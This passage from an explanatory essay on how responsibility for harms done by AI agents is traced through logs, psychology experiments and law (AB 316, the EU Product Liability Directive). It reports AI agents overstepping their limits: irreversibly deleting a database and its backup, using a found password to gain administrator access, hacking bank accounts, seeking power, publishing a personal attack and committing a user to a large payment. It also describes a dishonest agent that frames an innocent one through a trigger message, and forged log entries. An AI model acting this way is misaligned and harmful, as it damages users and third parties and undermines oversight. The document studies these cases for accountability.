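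Du and Chen tested the system on agents solving school mathematics problems, with a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined their answers and a verifier. The score was the distance between the reported responsibility and the true grades, so lower was better. Without access to the correct answers, the system scored 0.159, against 0.589 for a language-model judge and 0.223 for a method based on the Shapley value. Between 95% and 98% of the failures had two responsible agents, a solver that made the error and the combining agent that should have caught it, so a judge that has to name a single agent would miss the other in these cases.

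On simulated factory accidents modelled on public records, the system made no errors. This mainly confirms that it computes its definition correctly, because the grades it was checked against came from the same family of definitions. A more independent result comes from 300 accidents in which nobody was at fault. The system assigned no blame in any of them, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even when the instructions offered "none" as an answer.

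The limits are considerable:

- Computing time doubles with each additional candidate message, and about eight candidates take one second. At that rate, 20 would take over an hour and 30 about seven weeks.
- The system needs to rerun the agents. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version named the right step 32.1% of the time, within the range of ordinary judges using the same model.
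- It handles only harms that begin at a definite moment, so it does not cover damage that builds up gradually.
- In 69.8% of cases, changing the list of duties changed who was culpable, although the causes stayed the same.

Du and Chen also show that a dishonest agent can turn an innocent one into a cause. The dishonest agent behaves well unless it sees a particular harmless message from the innocent agent, and then it does the damage. The harm would not have happened without that message, so the message passes the but-for test. In 600 simulated incidents of this kind, the innocent agent always received the maximum grade as a cause, but the system never found it culpable, because it had broken no duty.

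### What a log has to record

These methods can use only what was recorded. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for tracing responsibility after the event. The log must show what the agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it. It must also show the context, including retries, approvals and handovers between agents. It must contain enough information to check whether the agent followed the rules, and it must link each action to the people and programs behind it. Finally, it must be protected against undetected changes.

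Even a long log can omit information that an investigator needs. If a company forbids deleting a database without approval but its log has no field for approvals, an investigator cannot tell from the log whether the agent complied. A missing entry is also ambiguous, because it may mean that nothing happened or that nobody recorded it. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent sends an email containing customer data. The log shows the query and the email, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version or that a person approved the revised one. Without those entries, it is unclear whether the agent followed the rules or found a way around them.

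For the server log, the formal accounts make some of these requirements more specific:

| The log needs to show | Question it settles |
|---|---|
| how many files each command erased | whether step 6 or the wipe at step 7 destroyed the data |
| whether the agent or a script issued a command | whether restoring the backup triggered its second deletion |
| failed and repeated commands, with their results | which of two attempts deleted the backup |
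| what existed before the first entry | whether the harm began before the log did |
| the text the agent read before each choice | whether a replay starts from the same history |

Raj and colleagues point out that many companies hide their models' reasoning, so the original mistake may occur in text that the investigator cannot see and become visible only several steps later. The log might therefore not show when the server agent decided to delete the database, which Beckers's account of responsibility depends on.

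Protection against tampering matters as much as completeness. Nian and colleagues distinguish logs that anyone can edit, logs that only allow additions, logs in which each entry contains a code computed from the previous one, and logs with digital signatures that outsiders can check. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Du and Chen inserted forged messages into signed and unsigned copies of the same record. The forgeries led the analysis to blame an innocent agent in all 450 trials on the unsigned copy but did not change the verdict on the signed copy.

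## How people and the law assign harm done by AI agents, up to 2026

Even with a complete, signed log, someone must decide which recorded action caused the harm, and in court that may be a jury. Judges do not expect jurors to apply a formal definition of causation. In *Stapley v Gypsum Mines* (1953), Britain's House of Lords held that courts must decide causation "as a properly instructed and reasonable jury would decide it", rather than by a logical or scientific theory. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a reason to study how ordinary people pick out causes.

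### The later action and the broken rule

Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, tested whether people favour the last action before an effect. In their scenario, Alice and Zoe share a company's central computer. Nobody knows that the computer sends an empty email whenever two people are logged in at once. The researchers varied who logged in first, whether Zoe was breaking a company rule by logging in, and the result. In some versions the computer deleted dangerous spam, and in others it deleted important customer emails. In total, 1,283 people each read one of 18 versions and said who caused the result.

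When the result was neutral and nobody broke a rule, 81.5% of participants said that both were the cause if the two logged in at the same moment. If one logged in half an hour after the other, only 39.5% named both, and 43.9% named the later one alone. The but-for test makes both logins causes in either case, because the email needs two logins. The causal chain also contains both, with the later login as the primary cause, but many participants left out the earlier login altogether.

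People gave more weight to a broken rule than to the order of the logins. When Zoe broke the rule and both logged in together, 80.4% named her as the only cause. Even when she logged in first and Alice came later, 62.7% did so. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of situations by normality also favours Zoe's login as the cause, since undoing it removes a breach of the rules. But the rule existed only to keep somebody free to answer the phone, and had nothing to do with emails. Similarly, an investigator who learned that the server agent obtained its access outside permitted hours might choose step 3 as the cause for a reason unrelated to the lost data.

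Participants' answers also depended on the result. When the logins were simultaneous and nobody had broken a rule, 43.2% of participants said that neither person was the cause if the computer deleted customer emails, compared with 11.1% if it sent an empty email. Since nobody could have foreseen either result, Reuter and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to call someone the cause of a harm that was bad luck. If so, participants were partly answering a question about responsibility, which the formal accounts keep separate from causation.

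Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, found that in sequences of events that ended badly, participants rated intentional actions, and actions with more foreseeable results, as more causal as well as more blameworthy. Across three experiments with 1,302 participants, *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* reports milder judgments when a longer chain or weaker links separated an action from the harm. The effect of distance was small once the researchers controlled for factors that earlier studies had not separated from it. Engelmann (2022), in *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, explains this leniency by foreseeability. People see a chain as less reliable than a direct connection, so they assume that the agent was less able to foresee the harm.

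Distance may have the opposite effect when one agent takes every step. Frenga, Schweitzera and McCrea (2024), in *Reversal of Fortune*, reasoned that people can see extra steps as extra chances to intervene, and would then blame someone more for letting them pass. In the server log, the agent could have restored the backup at step 5 but sent a report instead.

### The person who orders a harm and the person who does it

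Cheung and colleagues studied chains in which one person's action leads to another's. In their main story, Adam gives Ben instructions for attacking Veronica, Ben carries out the attack, and Veronica dies. Ninety participants rated how far each man was the cause. After the researchers converted the ratings into shares, Ben's was 58.4% and Adam's 41.6%. Participants also gave Ben more blame and thought he deserved more punishment. Criminal law in the United States and the United Kingdom does not treat the person who carries out a killing as more culpable simply for having done it.

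The but-for test does not explain the preference for Ben. In the last of the four studies, 384 participants estimated how likely the death would have been without each man. On average, they put it at 14.8% without Adam and 22.6% without Ben, and the second figure was higher largely because they expected Adam to replace Ben. They saw Adam as more necessary but still rated Ben as more of a cause. Participants who thought Adam would have hired somebody else also rated Adam as more causal, but none of these estimates predicted their ratings of Ben.

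This limits what a purely counterfactual theory can say about ordinary judgment. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) extended Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, a counterfactual measure of how close an agent came to making the difference, by adding how important the agent seemed before anybody acted. Their model accounted for earlier results about people who act as a group. In Cheung and colleagues' chains, though, people assign more responsibility to the person who completes the harm for some reason besides difference-making. Cheung and colleagues mention physical contact with the victim and the last opportunity to prevent the death, but only the second could apply to a server agent.

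Participants judged Adam less harshly than Ben when Adam wanted only to have Veronica roughed up. When he wanted her dead, the difference shrank, and in one study it was no longer statistically significant.

### When one of the two is an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, replaced one of the people with an AI system. In their story, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself that hacking is the best way to do so and hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Fifty participants rated the AI and Brown on scales from 0 to 100. As a cause of the harm, the AI scored 80.4 on average and Brown 42.2. Participants also thought the AI was more to blame and better able to foresee the result.

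A second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided. In every version, the AI did the hacking and Brown wanted money for a political campaign.

| What the AI decided | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, since Brown told it to hack the bank | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| the method, after Brown asked for money | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
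| the goal and the method, after Brown mentioned his plans | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The AI's transfers complete the harm in all three versions, so the primary cause is the same. Participants favoured the AI as the cause only when it had chosen the method. Berreby and colleagues' distinction between choices and automatic events comes closest to matching this pattern. Under that distinction, Brown's order causes the theft if the AI merely executes orders, but only enables it if the AI chooses to hack.

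Giving the AI its own goal made no significant difference beyond the effect of letting it choose the method. In the last version, the user, Brown, asked for nothing and only talked about his political ambitions, and the AI then began to seek power. Participants still gave him 48 points out of 100 as a cause.

The third study swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to hack the bank and the person did it, the person scored 83.1 as a cause and the AI 56.6. When the AI asked only for money and the person thought of hacking, the person scored above 90 and the AI below 30. Across both role arrangements, people judged whoever did the hacking to be the main cause if the request was innocent, and the human to be the main cause if the request was an explicit order to hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI has little freedom to refuse an order, whereas a person can always say no.

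In the fourth study, 159 participants also judged the AI's developer, who in one version released the system knowing from tests that it could attack banks, and in the other skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the user when the user had ordered the hack, and about as causal as the AI when the AI had chosen it. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. This is some evidence against the fear of a responsibility gap.

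The last study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the system chose the method, the tool scored 78.4 as a cause, the model 68.7 and the user 25.0. The user had scored 50.9 when the AI was described as a single system, so describing it in more detail halved the user's rating. A company could exploit this before a jury by presenting its product as many components. The effect conflicts with the formal accounts, in which adding a cause to the chain does not reduce the role of the others.

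Each of the five studies used one story, and their participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. The stories stated each party's contribution as a fact, which an investigator with a real log can rarely do. More importantly for the server log, the experiments by Reuter, Cheung, Carro and their colleagues all divide the steps among different agents, so they do not test how people treat one agent that deletes a backup, restores it and deletes it again. They do show that people favour the completing action when the agent chose it freely, and that an earlier breach of the rules or an earlier order can override this preference.

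### What the law asks

A participant can give an AI 80 points out of 100 for a bank theft, but the bank cannot recover its money from the AI. Liability has to fall on a person or a company, usually the user, the business that deployed the agent or the developer. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes California's AB 316, a law approved in October 2025, as preventing defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

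AB 316 does not determine how to divide liability among the people who remain. Yao proposes to do this by comparing the person's plan with the steps the agent took. There are three types of interaction, one of which has two forms:

| Interaction | Example | Closest existing doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | a person directs each step | rules on defective products and warnings |
| Collaborative planning, where the AI pursues a person's goal | an agent books a flight | hiring an independent contractor |
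| Collaborative planning, where a person follows the AI's advice | lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| Autonomous drift | a companion chatbot gradually begins to encourage self-harm | an employee's "frolic" |

Someone who hires an independent contractor specifies the result and leaves the method to the contractor, and is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. An employer is not liable for harm an employee does during a frolic, which is a substantial departure from the employee's duties for the employee's own purposes. In both comparisons the AI takes the place of a person the victim could have sued, so Yao moves the liability to the developer or to the business that deployed the agent. For drift, the developer would be strictly liable, without proof of carelessness, for selling a system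 that could abandon the user's plan without checking.

To classify a case, a court would take the harmful step and ask four questions of the log:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did the step cross a high-risk boundary, for example because it was irreversible, without confirmation?

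If the server agent deleted the database to free up disk space, as part of its job of running the servers, the chain of subgoals is intact and the deletion is collaborative planning, even if the agent exceeded its permissions. If nothing in the log connects the deletion to the job, it is drift. In both cases the agent should have asked before an irreversible act, and this duty is clearest at step 6, the only irreversible step. A safeguard that examined each command separately could miss that the step was irreversible, because deleting a database is irreversible only when no backup is left.

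To use these four questions, a court must already know which step was harmful, but a log may contain several candidates. The formal accounts could help by narrowing the candidates to steps 3, 4 and 6, leaving out the report and the wipe. The court could then ask the four questions about each remaining step.

European Union law makes it less important to identify which of an agent's actions caused the harm. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect. It can also presume the defect, the link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely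 but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

The court presumes that the defect caused the damage, not that a particular action did. Someone whose AI assistant destroyed their family photographs could therefore win without establishing which of its deletions was decisive. The company in the server example could not claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes.

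### Two incidents

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Matplotlib plotting library, reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after the project rejected its code contribution. According to Yao, the agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, submit fixes, respond to activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and write a blog. The operator gave it few instructions and did not review the post.

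If the effect is that the attack is public, the primary cause is publishing the post. Writing the post is an indirect cause, and so is the operator's decision to give the agent a blog, if the log goes back that far. The operator's failure to review the post is not in the chain because it is an omission, but Karimian's passive responsibility would include it if a review would have stopped the post.

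The causal role of the code rejection is harder to judge. Without it, the agent would probably not have written the attack, so it passes the but-for test. It would also be part of the causal chain if the modeller specified that the agent could write about a rejection only after one had occurred. But rejecting code is ordinary work for a maintainer, and no court would reduce Shambaugh's claim because of it. A normality ranking also selects the attack over the rejection, because the attack was the abnormal event.

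According to Yao, the operator's liability depends on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether the operator ignored warning signs. The developer may bear the main liability if the system could publish damaging claims without any review. The court needs to know that publishing was the harmful step, because a review would have had to happen at that point, but it doesn't otherwise need to determine the agent's own share of the causation.

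The other incident, which Yao takes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026, shows a problem with blaming the completing action. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

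The agent's agreement is the primary cause of the unwanted commitment, but at most an indirect cause of the lost money. The primary cause of that loss is Heyneman's own payment. Hart and Honoré might reply that a payment under threat is not a free act, though Heyneman could have stayed away. Yao avoids the difficulty by asking whether the user ever approved the sponsorship as a way of getting to Davos. Under that test, a general request for meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment, and the developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent agree to one without a spending limit or confirmation.

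Dividing causation more finely among the agent's own steps would not change who pays in either incident. The division matters more when different parties control different steps. If one company supplies the model that plans a deletion and another supplies the tool that performs it, a court has to know whether the plan or the execution went wrong. The division also matters when a later action would have caused the same loss. A company that supplied only the disk-wiping tool in the seven-step log would want to show that step 6 had already destroyed the data.

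### Whether the agent's act breaks the chain

Some of the people behind an agent can reasonably argue that its choice should end their liability. A user who asks an agent for money has not chosen hacking, does not control how the agent works and may have no reason to expect a crime. Hart and Honoré's rule would protect this user if the agent's act counted as free and informed. Study participants judged similarly, rating Brown as less of a cause when the AI chose the method. Yao reaches a similar result through the frolic rule.

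The argument that an AI agent's act breaks the chain of causation is much weaker for developers and deployers. If the act broke the chain to everyone behind it, the victim would have nobody to sue, and a developer could reduce its liability by giving its agents more freedom. The traditional doctrine does not require this result, because only the act of a responsible agent displaces an earlier cause, and it is doubtful that current AI systems qualify.

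A developer may object that it could not have foreseen the particular harm, because it cannot predict which steps an agent will take. One answer, which Yao attributes to the legal scholar Anat Lior, is that courts can ask whether the general type of failure was foreseeable. A developer that gives an agent permission to delete files can expect it to delete the wrong ones sometimes, without foreseeing the exact steps. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but not that it shows how to divide fault among several parties.

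Under the contractor comparison, a user who controls less of the method is less likely to be liable. Moving liability from the user to the developer in this way rewards operators who don't watch their agents, like the one in the Matplotlib case. Yao would limit this by holding users partly at fault if they knowingly grant broad autonomy, and by holding missing log entries against whichever party controlled the logging. The proposal is based on American law, and nobody has yet tested it against court decisions.

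In the server example the company is both the victim and the user, so the question is how much of its loss it can recover from the agent's developer. Step 3 could matter more than either deletion. If the company gave the agent administrator access and told it to work without asking, its own decision contributed to the loss and should reduce its damages. If the agent got that access with a password it happened to find, the company's share would be smaller, though it might still be responsible for leaving the password where an agent could read it and for keeping only one backup.
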